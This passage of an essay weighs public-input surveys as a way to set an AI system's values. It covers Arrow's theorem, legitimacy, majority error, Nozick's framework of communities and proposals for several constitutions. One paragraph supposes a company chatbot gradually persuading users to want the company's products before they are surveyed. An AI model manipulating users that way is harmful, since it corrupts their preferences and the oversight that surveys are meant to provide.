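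Well-designed rules can have these problems too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, cites results going back to Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can always meet a few mild conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the outcome. Developers can still pick a reasonable rule, but they have to decide which condition to give up. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on legal principles, including a trustee's duty to be impartial between beneficiaries. That duty would rule out favouring group A for its members' wealth, but it wouldn't break the circle, because the three groups are in exactly the same position.

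### A fair process and a good future

Advocates of public input often argue that it makes an AI's aims more *legitimate*, because the people affected have had a say and so have a reason to accept the result even if they would have chosen something else. Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines. Rose (2026) makes a more practical case in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. Rose thinks that Americans distrust the government and technology executives, and that giving the public a voice could rebuild confidence.

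Whether a survey gives the public control over a model's values depends on what happens when the public and the company disagree. OpenAI set aside a popular request for tailored political content. It may well have been right, since people who judge one reply at a time don't see what millions of such replies could do to an election. But if the company can overrule the public, the public is only advising it. If a company presents that as democratic control, people may trust it less when they find out they can be overruled.

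Surveys are easier to justify as a check on developers' assumptions. The Americans in Huang and colleagues' study asked for accessibility, which Anthropic's constitution hadn't specifically addressed, and the resulting model showed less bias about disability. Developers can benefit from learning what they missed even if they don't believe that majorities are always right.

The main objection is that popularity doesn't make a future good. Baum points out that appealing to the wisdom of crowds is circular unless wisdom is judged by some standard other than the crowd's own opinion. Even with such a standard, a majority can be reliably wrong. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding people lowers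 that figure. The second case is a serious possibility for questions about the interests of animals or future people.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take this worry further. They argue that the best futures are a narrow target, and that a society most people would call wonderful could still miss most of the possible value. One of their reasons is that a future's value may depend on several factors multiplied together, so a serious failure in one ruins the total. For example, a popular utopia might treat existing people very well but mistreat artificial minds, a problem few respondents would think to mention. Smaller shortfalls also compound, so a utopia that achieved 80% on each of ten factors would have about 11% of the best possible value (0.8^10).

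This conclusion depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, the same utopia would achieve 80%, which many people might consider close enough. The argument also gives developers no reason to trust themselves over the public, because they would find a narrow target hard to hit too. It works better as an argument against permanently fixing an AI's aims on anyone's present vision, including one that wins a survey.

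Using survey results in this way would also give people a reason to rig them. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers how people might do this, even by altering society through fertility policy or genocide. Milder forms of manipulation are more likely. A campaign could recruit its supporters onto a survey panel, or a company's chatbot could gradually persuade users to want what the company sells before the company surveys them. Developers would then need a moral view about which influences are acceptable. Baum suggests they might also consider basing an AI's ethics on something other than social choice.

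The case for public input seems strong for ordinary assistants to the extent that mistakes are visible and companies can correct them. It is much weaker for a system whose actions would determine how everyone lives for centuries.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less ambitious aim than satisfying everyone's preferences. Under this proposal, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and are agreed on by the people it affects. A system that arranges shifts at the cleaner's hospital would need norms about fairness, privacy and rest, but it wouldn't need to know whether she prefers a green utopia or a futurist one.

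This suits the existing public-input projects, since they asked about an assistant's role. People with incompatible visions may find it easier to agree on how a shift planner should behave than on what society should look like in 2100. The proposal also limits the damage if a survey gets people's values wrong, because the system isn't supposed to redesign society around them.

But somebody still has to decide who counts as affected. If only managers and current staff negotiate the norms, patients have no say. Existing roles may also be unfair, and an AI that fits into a bad system of shifts could make that system harder to change. The proposal is weakest for AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy, since no human role has settled norms for that. A survey of ideal societies might help people discuss whether such a role should exist.

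### Many communities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick rejected the search for one best society, arguing that people differ so much that no single community is likely to be best for everyone. He proposed instead a *framework* in which people can found communities, join any that will accept them, and leave. A community can impose strict rules on its members as long as they are free to leave. Nobody has to aggregate people's visions of utopia, because each group could live in its own.

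Nozick distinguished utopians who want to force everyone into their society from those who hope to persuade everyone and those who only want their society to exist somewhere. His framework accommodates all but the first group. A typical survey question about the best society doesn't separate these groups, so the answers probably exaggerate conflict, because two people with opposite visions may be happy to leave each other alone.

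The framework doesn't remove every conflict. If group B wants half the planet to stay wild, owning a third of it won't be enough, and pollution or a dangerous technology from one community can harm the others. Leaving may also be unrealistic. The cleaner would need savings, a job and a community that accepted her, and she might have to move away from her children. People born in a strict community may not know what else exists. Some authority has to enforce the right to leave and keep the communities from attacking each other, and people will disagree about how much power to give it. Someone who thinks a practice is seriously wrong also won't find it acceptable just because it happens in another community.

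AI developers face a smaller version of the same problem when they offer different systems to different people. OpenAI suggests that it could eventually define several sets of defaults. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly chosen Americans study AI for three months and then select three constitutions. Federal contracts would go only to developers whose models follow one of them. Three constitutions would leave users more choice than one, but the group would still have to decide what all three must forbid.

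Surveys would have to ask different questions to help with that decision. The cleaner described where she would like to live. A survey for Nozick's framework would also ask her what she would let other communities do, what every child should learn about life elsewhere, how much help people should get if they want to leave, and which risks no community should be free to take.
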